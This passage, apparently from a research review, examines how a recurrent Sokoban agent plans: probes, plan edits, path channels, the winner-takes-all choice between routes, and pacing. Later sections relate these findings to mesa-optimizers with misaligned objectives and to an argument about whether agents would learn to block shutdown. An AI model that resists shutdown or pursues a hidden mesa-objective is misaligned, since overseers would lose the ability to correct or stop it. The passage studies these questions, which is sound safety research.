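| Box push direction | 3 by 3 patch | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

The network clearly gathers information at each square about what will happen there later. It also stores this information locally, since a larger patch helps the raw-board probes much more than it helps the probes on the network. But the raw-board comparison is weak, because a linear probe that sees one square gets no information about where the walls and targets are on the rest of the board, whereas the network has already combined information from the whole board. The gap rules out the possibility that the probes compute the answers themselves from the local board contents, but it doesn't show how the network computed them.

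Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually joined into paths for the agent and routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Some arrows were missing or wrong, more often in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes. The network almost always corrected these errors on later moves.

The routes also develop over time. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read the arrows after each tick. In all three layers, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. Bush and colleagues treat this match as a measure of the plan's quality, but it only measures how well the arrows predict what the agent will do, and an agent could follow a bad plan. Since the same agent also solves more levels after standing still, it is reasonable to think that the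 routes themselves improve.

A set of corridor levels connects the two findings. Each level had the trap described above, with a box beside a target at the entrance and another box and target at the far end. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels. That result alone could also arise because information takes longer to cross a longer distance. In examples from the longest corridors, the probes showed that this information included the agent's predicted path, which grew backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the network changed the direction in which it was going to push the first box.

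### Changing the routes

Bush and colleagues changed these arrows to find out whether the agent follows them. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. They then rotated and reflected each level to get 200 of each kind. When the arrows were left unchanged, the agent took the shorter option.

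In each edit, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to every square on the short route at every step. They also added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns of similar size from untrained, random probes.

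| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained patterns worked far better than random ones nearly everywhere. The weakest case was the box's route in layer 1. For the agent's path, random edits worked about 30% of the time on average, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points between random probes. Disturbing every square on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

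Much of the edit's effect came from its "never" part. Without it, success fell for both kinds of level, and much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". A more cautious reading of the agent's results is therefore that the edit may act like an imaginary wall across the short path, leaving the agent only one path to take. The box results are harder to explain that way, because the direction pattern has more effect on its own.

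Changes in the unedited squares also support the stronger reading. The researchers set a direction only at the start of the long route. In their examples, the network's arrows traced the rest of that route after four steps, so the network appears to have built a new plan around the edit.

The edits in these tests made the agent act less efficiently, but damage to a network can do that too, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make it act better. They used 200 corridor levels with the same trap. The agent solved most of these levels with thinking time and none without it, and they tested the edits without it. In some tests they marked the corridor entrance as a square that the agent would enter, and in others they marked the first box for a push out of the way. Both kinds of edit led the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. In layer 2, marking the entrance was very effective,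 while marking the box did no better than a random edit. In layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the entrance. Random damage is unlikely to make an agent solve a puzzle, so this is good evidence that the network uses the arrows to choose its moves.

Bush and colleagues also compared the agent at 50 points in its training, one every million steps. At each point they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when it had five thinking steps. The better the probes could read the directions, the more the agent gained from thinking time. This would be expected if thinking time helps by improving the plan. But many abilities improve together early in training, so these two would probably correlate even if neither depended on the other. The link also seems to weaken later in training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the gain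 from thinking appeared within the first 70 million steps, and on medium levels the gain then declined slowly even as the agent kept improving.

### The same probes on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for two billion steps, eight times as long, and trained probes for nearly the same two concepts on hard levels. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probe for box directions identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so the network can represent box moves further ahead than the length of a typical solution.

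They then tested whether editing the network would change a single move. Let h be the activations for a square and p the probe's weights for a direction. The edit was

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that brings the probe's score for the direction to at least a chosen level, α. With α at 30, the edit raises a score of 4 to 30 and leaves a score of 35 unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. In 24,000 tests, they counted how often the agent then moved as the edit specified.

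| What the probe predicts | Probe score | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure allows any alternative move that avoids an obvious deadlock. The researchers introduced it because the agent often ignored edits that would have spoilt the level, such as one that pushed a box against a wall it would later have to leave. An average below 50% may therefore be partly due to the network correcting bad plans. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something similar in a nearly empty level. The agent pushed a box as they directed for four steps, but when they stopped editing, it found a shorter route and took it. But they also suggest that the network may simply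 have malfunctioned, because they edited one square and left contradictory information on others.

These results look much weaker than those of Bush and colleagues, especially for the agent's own path (7.1% against 90% or more), but the two experiments tested different things. Bush and colleagues used levels that always had a second working route. On a hard level, most alternatives to the agent's chosen move are useless or make the level unsolvable, so an agent that plans well should resist them. Bush and colleagues also edited every square of the short route at each step, which left the network little information that contradicted the edits, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square.

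The edits also differed. Bush and colleagues added the same pattern regardless of what the network already represented. Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted the size of the edit to each case, and say this was necessary to get any effect on hard levels. The agents also had different amounts of training and saw the board in different formats. Neither paper measures how much each difference contributes, so one can't treat the higher figures as an overestimate or the lower ones as a failed replication.

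The hard levels are the better guide to ordinary behaviour because nobody designed them to have two good solutions. On these levels, the network's plan for the boxes substantially influences its moves. It is less clear whether the network plans the agent's steps separately or mostly derives them from what has to happen to the boxes. Bush and colleagues suspect that it mostly derives them.

### How well the results meet the definitions

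Taufeeque and colleagues count a plan as causally represented if a simple model, called a probe, can read it from the network and if changing the network changes the plan accordingly. Their probe for box directions easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how strictly that condition is applied. Half of all edits to a box's direction worked, and at least one edit worked in four out of five positions. The probes for the agent's steps meet the first condition less well and the second only weakly.

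A plan is supposed to be a sequence of actions, but the arrows form a map. They show where each box will go but not when, and if the agent will cross a square twice, they show only the next crossing. Taufeeque's definition allows for this, because it gives the simple model the board as it will be at a later step and requires it to predict only the action the agent will take there. One can then follow an arrow from the present board, update the board, and follow the next arrow. The map doesn't give a clear order for dealing with the boxes. The probes for the next box and the next target were meant to find that order, but editing them rarely changed what the agent did.

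The first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions is that the agent forms plans, and the evidence for this is strong. The arrows join boxes to targets, become more accurate with each tick, and predict moves far in advance. The condition that plans influence action also has good support, particularly from the corridor levels that the agent could solve only after an edit. Together these results are enough to show look-ahead, because the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

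The remaining condition, that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, has the weakest support. Most of the evidence is examples from handmade levels. In one, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, and a few ticks later they showed a longer route that avoided this. In another, the arrows showed two boxes going to the same target, and then showed a new route for the one that could go elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a new route in all five published examples. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, it switched to the shortcut in three of five. These examples don't show how often the network revises a bad plan.

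The agent also fails on some levels. Taufeeque and colleagues show one in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. It resolved this kind of conflict in the examples from Bush and colleagues. If the agent reliably predicted the result of its plan, it would notice that the second box had nowhere to go.

The best causal evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from the corridor edits. When the researchers marked the entrance as part of the agent's future path, the agent stopped pushing the box into it, even though they hadn't edited the box's route. So one part of a plan can make the network change another part that conflicts with it. Bush and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the network predicts the consequences of its actions. But the experiments don't rule out that it has learned only a local rule for repairing routes that collide, and never estimates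 how well a whole plan would turn out. Nobody has yet found a score that the network assigns to one plan and compares with another plan's score.

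## How does the Sokoban network build a plan, and is that search?

The Sokoban network stores routes and follows them, but probes can't show how it finds a route or whether it compares one route with another. Taufeeque and colleagues investigated both questions in 2025 by studying the weights of their own DRC(3,3). They found that the network draws routes from the boxes and from the targets at the same time, erases routes that run into obstacles, and lets the remaining routes compete until one wins.

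### Path channels

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so it works like a map. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them map future moves, which they call *path channels*. If the agent is going to push a box down two squares and then right two squares, box-down channels are active on the first two squares of the route and box-right channels are active on the next two.

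| Channels | Number | What they mark | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | Not reported |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next move, on every square | 4 | The same move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
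| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | Not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | Not reported |

For the last column, the researchers edited channels in 10,000 situations and counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative move. The channels with near-perfect scores pass the chosen move to the network's output, so their scores show how the network turns a plan into an action but little about how it plans. The score for box movement matters more. It is only slightly above the earlier probe's 82.5%, but the researchers achieved it without training a probe. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

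Two other checks support the labels. In the ablation described earlier, erasing the path channels' memory did far more damage than erasing the other channels' memory. The researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board. For box-movement channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 21% with the real activations, which rose to 66% when the predictions also used the future moves of the agent and the boxes.

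Probes could show only the next time something would cross a square, but the channels also store later crossings. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right, and another will later cross it downwards. A short-term channel marks the push to the right, and a long-term channel stores the push down. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term channel for right suppresses the short-term channel for down. The suppression then ends, and the push down also appears in the short-term channel for down.

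The weights also help to show that the network derives some of the agent's steps from the boxes' routes and plans others separately. It copies each box's route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. The agent-movement channels then extend separate paths to get the agent to the boxes.

### Drawing a route from both ends

A route starts where the network detects a box, a target or the agent. The encoder, which turns the picture of the board into numbers, consists of two layers with no nonlinear step between them. The researchers could therefore multiply its weights W₁ and W₂ by the weights W that carry its output into a path channel, and get a single filter:

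A = W W₂ W₁.

Each filter covers 9 by 9 squares and shows directly which objects it responds to. For a box-right channel, these filters typically mark squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the route. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how each square's activation depends on its neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel at every square. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5, so the agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The encoder marks squares 1 and 4. The forward kernel passes activation one square to the right, from 1 to 2, and the backward kernel passes it one square to the left, from 4 to 3. The box-right channel now contains the whole route.

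The kernels would also mark the target and the square behind the box, but the encoder and the channels that detect targets prevent this by adding negative values there. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

This picture is an idealised average. Many kernels match it, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two. The network uses several channels for each direction across its layers, so it can extend a route by several squares in a single step. On a 20-by-20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

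Bush and colleagues had earlier shown examples of the network planning box routes on boards without the agent. That makes sense if the network can start these routes from the boxes and targets alone.

### Erasing a dead end

Walls produce negative activation, and the extension kernels carry negative values along a route as well as positive ones. In a 20-by-20 level, for example, a route growing backwards from the target reached a fork between continuing up and turning left. Because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, it went up, met a wall, turned left and met another wall. Activation at the second wall became strongly negative. The negative values spread back along the route and weakened it at the fork, so the left turn there took over. The new route then joined the part growing from the box.

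To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones. The network then kept the bad route and extended it through the wall.

They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when a planned move lost more than half of its activation in one step, after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the negative value positive stopped the planned move from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. They expected the lower figure, because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing competing moves.

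Negative values therefore cause much of the erasing, at least for moves further in the future. But the test included only moments when a move was already fading next to a negative value, so it can't show how often the network fails to erase a bad route or how often it finds a good one afterwards.

### Choosing between two equal routes

If a box can reach its target by two routes, the network has to drop one. On each square, the short-term box channels reinforce themselves and subtract from the channels for other directions, so a small lead grows. In a simplified example, each direction gains half its own strength and loses half its rival's at every update. Strengths of 0.52 and 0.50 then become 0.53 and 0.49, then 0.55 and 0.47, then 0.59 and 0.43. The researchers call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It doesn't affect the long-term channels, so a plan for later moves can survive while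 the network settles the current one.

They built a level to watch this happen. In it, a box has two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. By the second tick of the first step, both routes are visible, and the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen the routes from both ends and carry them around their corners. On the third tick of the second step, the sixth tick overall, box-right fades on the box's square, leaving box-down as the stronger channel. The kernels keep extending the plan until the second tick of the third step, when only the route that goes down first remains.

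The box-down channel wins because it reinforces itself slightly more than the box-right channel does, not because its route is better. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the choice depends on these weights.

### The same structure in other networks

All of these experiments used one trained network. To check whether the structure was particular to that network, the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starts. Using an automatic rule to identify channels that predicted future moves, they found 28 to 36 in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. Every network had both short-term and long-term channels. The rule is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7 against the hand labels in the original network.

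All four new networks also had extension kernels. The evidence for winner-takes-all is slightly weaker, because the paper's main text reports it in all four networks but its appendix reports the typical pattern in most networks. This replication compared channels and average weights but did not repeat the edits and ablations.

Winner-takes-all appears early in training. The researchers tracked it in the original network with the score

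(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where *self* is the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves, and *cross* is the average weight to channels for other directions. The score rose sharply from about −1 and reached +1 after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. This makes the change look more sudden than it was. The score is exactly +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are. The weights went on growing long after that, to about 0.5 for *self* and −0.2 for *cross*. By 19 million steps, then, the directions had begun to suppress each other, but much more weakly than they did later.

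### A partial model of the game

The extension kernels encode how Sokoban works. The forward kernel for box-right shifts activation one square to the right, just as pushing a box right moves the box. The kernels for the other directions do the equivalent, and negative values at walls mark impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned *transition model*, which predicts the next state from a given state and action. Future reward was the only thing the network was trained to predict.

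A full transition model takes a position and an action and returns the whole next position, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. The Sokoban kernels supply only the square where a box would go. They don't update the rest of the board, including the box's old square, the agent's position, and the room left for other boxes. Other parts of the network cover some of this. One set of kernels computes where the agent must stand to push, and after each real move the new picture of the board deletes that move from the plan. But nobody has found a component that predicts a whole later board.

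A planner with an explicit model could predict the result of any action in any position. The kernels are much more specialised, because they encode the effects of the particular moves the network made in training. If a switch that stopped the game appeared on the board, the kernels would not represent its effect.

### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search in the strict sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. They had seen it replace one route with another, but had not found it representing two competing plans at the same time.

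The researchers had also looked for the value of each plan by training probes to predict the critic's output. Probes given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, perhaps just by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes given a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. They checked whether the single-square predictions matched the values of different plans, and found no such pattern.

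Their other evidence came from comparing the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines one position after another. The number of positions A* had to examine in a level was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed.

The later work weakens much of this case. The 2024 probes were trained to predict what the agent eventually did, and so to ignore routes that the network considered and dropped. The level with two equal routes shows that such routes can exist side by side for several ticks. The comparison with A* is also weak evidence. The network extends routes across the board in parallel, so its computing time should depend more on route length than on the number of positions a step-by-step search would visit. The part of the 2024 case that holds up best is the lack of a value for each plan.

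Bush and colleagues thought the algorithm strongly resembled parallelised bidirectional search, because many parts of the plan grew at once, from both boxes and targets. They presented this as a qualitative finding, based on watching probe arrows develop in handmade levels. The weights confirm that routes grow this way. But extending several parts of a plan at once is different from comparing alternatives, and the arrows alone could not show how the network chose between routes.

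The 2025 paper describes a mechanism for that choice. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that parts of the network correspond to four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan. The path channels and kernels cover much of the state representation and transition model, and the preference for straight lines is a plausible heuristic.

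The value function is the most doubtful of the four. A route that runs into a wall loses strength, which is a simple way of evaluating it by its consequences. But when two routes are equal, a bias in the weights decides between them without any evaluation. Routes also compete square by square, and nobody has found a part of the network that scores whole routes and compares them. The group's slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, claim only "sort of a value function".

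On this evidence, the network searches in a limited way. It generates alternative routes for a box, weakens those that fail and keeps one. The experiments don't show it generating several complete solutions to a level, such as ones that move the four boxes in different orders, and choosing the best.

The disagreement is also smaller than the different labels make it seem. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, and the 2025 paper describes the algorithm as bidirectional search. FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 work, had already called the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, but left open whether the network would behave like an agent that maximises a utility function.

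### Large levels and unexplained behaviour

The algorithm breaks down when routes get long. The network's final module accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, walls included, so to test larger boards Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The probe's moves matched the original module's 77.9% of the time in medium levels. On levels from a public collection, the network with the probe solved 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Many of the large levels are also harder in other ways, so size alone may not explain the gap.

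Long but simple levels test the effect of board size more directly. In one pattern, the agent pushes boxes through a zigzag of corridors. The network solves it on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones, however many thinking steps it gets. It also solves the level with the fork at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. On the 40 by 40 version, the activation fades as the route grows, and the network can't extend the route beyond 10 to 15 squares. Routes on the training boards rarely had to cover such distances.

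The researchers partly fixed this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain each layer's hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and the fork level up to 40 by 40, though the routes still faded on much larger levels. Because the fix was based on the diagnosis, its success is good evidence that fading caused the failures.

Stronger scaling is risky. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that stabilises longer paths, but its appendix shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on the 40 by 40 level, unable to backtrack. A simplified calculation suggests why. A route that keeps 80% of its strength with each square has 3.5% left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so every route, including the wrong ones, grows stronger as it gets longer.

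The account of the network is incomplete even on boards of normal size. The researchers could not interpret 21 of its channels, though they think these are not very useful. They also largely set aside the cell state, a second store that each layer carries from one update to the next. Replacing it with its average value at the start of each step lowered the network's performance by 21%, so the network uses the cell state in some way that the explanation omits.

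The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, even when it doesn't affect which plan is better. Extra thinking steps don't always help. In one level from the 2024 experiments, the network succeeds with up to 16 steps and fails with 32 or more.

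## What does the Sokoban network's planning favour, and how does it treat length?

When two routes for a box compete in the Sokoban network, the one with the stronger activation survives. If that strength tracked return, the network would always pick the shorter of two routes to the same target, because training subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step and discounted later rewards by 3% a step. In a level with a single box, the last push earns 11, counting 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With no moves other than pushes, a 7-push route would return about 8.5 and a 13-push route about 6.5.

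The network usually picks the shorter route too, but apparently for a different reason.

### A race between routes

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the path channels, which store the network's future moves, to the action values in Q-learning. The network passes positive and negative activation along a route, much as Q-learning passes the value of the food back to the junction in the maze.

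The network's activations don't seem to represent the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends connect first. Suppose it has marked the first and last squares of a 7-square route and a 13-square route, and each update adds one square at both ends. The short route is missing five squares and connects after three updates, while the long route is missing eleven and needs six. By then the short route's activations have grown stronger and begun to suppress the long route's.

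To separate the effect of a route's length from how quickly the network completed it, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both, then kept the 13-square route and erased the other. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it kept the short route instead.

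A single missing square changed which route won, as one would expect in a race. The short route would have won both times if an evaluator had tracked return, and the long one if the network simply favoured long routes. The researchers attribute the first result to the strength of the kernels that extend routes in straight lines, which let the long route arrive with more activation.

This result comes from one level, where the researchers made a long route compete with a short one by editing the network's memory. In ordinary play, two such routes would rarely be equally close to completion. It could happen when a shortcut opens after the network has planned a longer route, which may be why it switched to the shortcut in only three of the five examples that Bush and colleagues published.

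The case study supports the claim that when two routes can both connect on a board, their length does not determine which one the network chooses. The 2025 paper goes further and concludes that the path channels do not capture plan length at all. That is probably too strong, because on very large boards activation fades as a route grows, which puts long routes at a disadvantage.

### The critic may count squares

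The network also has a critic, which learned to predict future reward and so had to account for the penalty on each step. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. That would work reasonably well because the rewards for placing boxes and finishing a level are fixed, so among levels the agent will solve, the return depends mostly on how many steps are left.

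Some evidence for this comes from the group's 2024 paper, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's output. Probes given only each channel's average over the whole board explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation, almost as much as probes given a whole layer. Averaging removes information about where the active squares are but keeps how much activation there is, so it would preserve a count.

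The counting claim is still a conjecture. The number of planned squares also falls as the agent places boxes, so the averages might reflect the number of boxes left. A count also can't be the whole explanation, because a lost level with no routes left could have as few planned squares as a level that is almost finished. A direct test would add squares to a planned route and check whether the critic's prediction falls.

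If the conjecture is right, the network's critic predicts less reward for longer plans, but its plan selection ignores length and relies on short routes connecting first. The critic influences the agent's choices only through training. It can't correct the selection during play, because the critic and the policy are separate outputs of the network's final module and the critic's prediction does not feed back into the plan. The DRC therefore differs from the agent in the earlier shutdown example that used its critic to compare blocking with working.

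The difference may also explain why the group's 2024 probes found no value for each plan. If routes compete by strength of activation, and this strength does not track return, then the critic's output was the wrong quantity to train the probes on. Their failure is evidence that the network does not attach a copy of the critic's estimate to each plan. It is weaker evidence against the network evaluating plans in some cruder way.

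### Pacing

The agent sometimes lengthens its route by walking in a circle and returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, yet the agent still does this after two billion steps of training. The 2024 paper calls this *pacing* and argues that it gives the network time to improve its plan.

Even a short walk noticeably reduces an agent's return. An agent that expects a return of 5 and spends two steps walking away and back loses about 0.2 in step penalties and another 0.3 because its later rewards are delayed by two steps. Pacing is worthwhile only if it leads to a plan that adds slightly more than half a point to the expected return. A better plan can easily add that much if it stops the agent from pushing a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable.

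Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, after merging those that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps, when a bad push can do the most damage. On the hard levels, they used their probe for box directions to compare the plan during cycles with the plan outside them. Plans improve during an episode, so they matched each step in a cycle with a step at the same time in another episode.

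| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to move in cycles when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves 60% faster than usual. However, the comparison matched cases by time, not by the quality of the plan. A poor plan has more room to improve, so it might have improved just as quickly if the agent had walked straight ahead. The two groups compared also overlap, and the researchers accept that some cycles are accidental.

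Experiments that gave the network time to think are more convincing. When the researchers ran it for six thinking steps before the first move, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also waited until the agent was about to start a cycle and replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps, which had much the same effect as the cycle itself. FAR AI reports that 82% of cycles disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent 30 steps or more on the path it would have taken after the cycle, which is as long as the median solution to a training level.

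The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, and extra thinking steps remove just over 60% of its cycles. A network without memory would gain nothing from pacing, because it computes its plan from scratch at every step.

### Making it cheaper to wait

The original agent had to move at every step, so it could wait only by pacing in a circle. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents for 800 million steps with an extra action that does nothing, called a no-op. The penalty for moving was still 0.1, and the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. If the agents paced because they were waiting for a better plan, they should have switched to no-ops when the penalty was lower, but if pacing were just poor navigation, a lower penalty should have made little difference to it.

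The smaller the penalty for a no-op, the more often agents used no-ops instead of walking in cycles. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed about the same or fell slightly. This count excludes cycles after the last box an agent placed, because an agent in an unsolvable level walks in circles until time runs out. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, which the researchers describe as similar performance, although a ten-point difference is not trivial.

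This is good evidence that training rewarded waiting, but it doesn't show that the network represents a decision to wait. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of 31.0, compared with 12.8 for a baseline that always predicted a cycle. Indecision can also produce a cycle. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps right, returned, and went left. Training may have kept this wavering where it happened to be useful.

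### Waiting without a preference for length

Pacing delays the agent's progress, but it isn't evidence that the agent prefers longer runs. An agent that valued a longer run for its own sake would have no reason to stop pacing once it had received some thinking steps. The Sokoban agent mostly does stop, and it then solves the level, which ends the run. The no-op experiment also fits this explanation, because halving the penalty for waiting did not make the agents wait longer in total. This suggests that how long they wait depends on how much computation the plan needs.

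Pacing can shorten a run. In training, an unsolved level continued until a time limit of between 91 and 120 steps. An agent that paces for four steps and then solves the level in 30 more ends its run after 34. If it skips the pacing and traps a box, the run lasts at least 91. Pacing lengthens a run only if the agent would have solved the level just as well without it.

An agent can therefore delay the end of a task as a means to something else, which is also the worry about shutdown. But the Sokoban agent did not have to foresee that waiting would help, because it had many chances to wait during training, which reinforced waiting when the result was good. An agent that blocks shutdown for the first time would have to work out the benefit in advance, and pacing is no evidence that the network can do this.

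### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made a larger claim about what the network pursues, arguing that it settles whether agentic *mesa-optimizers* exist. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

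A learning algorithm such as gradient descent is an optimizer that searches through possible networks. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. The criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among options is its *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the *base objective* that training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek red things instead, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They call such a system pseudo-aligned. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the goal an observer would infer from what the system does.

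The Sokoban network meets much of this definition because it generates alternative routes for a box and keeps one, although nobody built it to do so. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the strengths of the routes as a learned value function. They say this function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step, but that the difference is harmless.

The definition's requirement of an explicitly represented objective is harder to meet, since no known part of the network scores whole plans. The activation that stores a route also determines its chance of survival, which depends on when the route connects and on biases in the weights. If this counts as a mesa-objective, the objective is something like "the route that connects first and most strongly". It matches the behavioural objective of solving levels quickly only because short routes usually connect first. The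 2025 paper also describes a mesa-optimizer more loosely than the original definition does, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the FAR AI work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a simpler network trained on labelled examples of 9 by 9 mazes. The network applies a local rule, blocking any square that has a single open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal, until nothing changes. In a maze with one route, only that route remains. The network finds it without proposing a second path or scoring either, so whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The Sokoban network does more, because it can hold two workable routes at once and drop one. But much of its work consists of similar local rules, such as spreading negative values back from a wall.

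The network is therefore a mesa-optimizer in the looser sense and a borderline case under the original definition. Even if it were a clear case, we still wouldn't know what kind of goal it has. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. The known selection mechanism in the Sokoban network ranks routes across a board. Researchers have not found it ranking futures that differ in how long the agent runs.

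### Why these agents do not test the no-gradient argument

Solving a Sokoban level ended the episode, so the agent could shorten its run by solving the level sooner. It then received the reward of 10 earlier and took fewer steps, each of which carried a penalty of 0.1. On levels it could solve, training therefore pushed it towards shorter runs. This contradicts the no-gradient argument's assumption that nothing an agent does in training affects how long a run lasts.

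The agent could affect an episode's length unless the level was unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues drew the time limit at random in training, so that episodes would not all end together and make the updates correlated. Once a box was permanently stuck, every action led to the same limit and the same total step penalty. This resembles the condition in the no-gradient argument, but the agent had already learned on other levels that finishing early brings more reward. It also never had an action that could change the time limit, in training or afterwards.

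The Sokoban results therefore can't show whether an agent that had no influence over episode length in training would later resist shutdown. They do show that the reward is a poor predictor of how a learned planner treats length. Training penalised every step, but the network came to favour short routes mainly because it forms them faster. To test the argument, researchers would have to train a planning agent on episodes whose length it could not change, then give it a switch that lengthens an episode.

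## What do the chess networks show, given that they were trained on search?

Researchers trained the small Sokoban networks in order to study them. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess programs in the world, and its developers trained its network to win games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that this network also looks ahead. But Leela learned by matching the choices of a search algorithm, so the finding is limited evidence about agents that learn from reward.

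### How Leela learns from search

When Leela plays in competitions, its network guides *Monte Carlo tree search*. This algorithm builds a tree of possible continuations, using the rules of chess to work out the position after each move. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At every position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score

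Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

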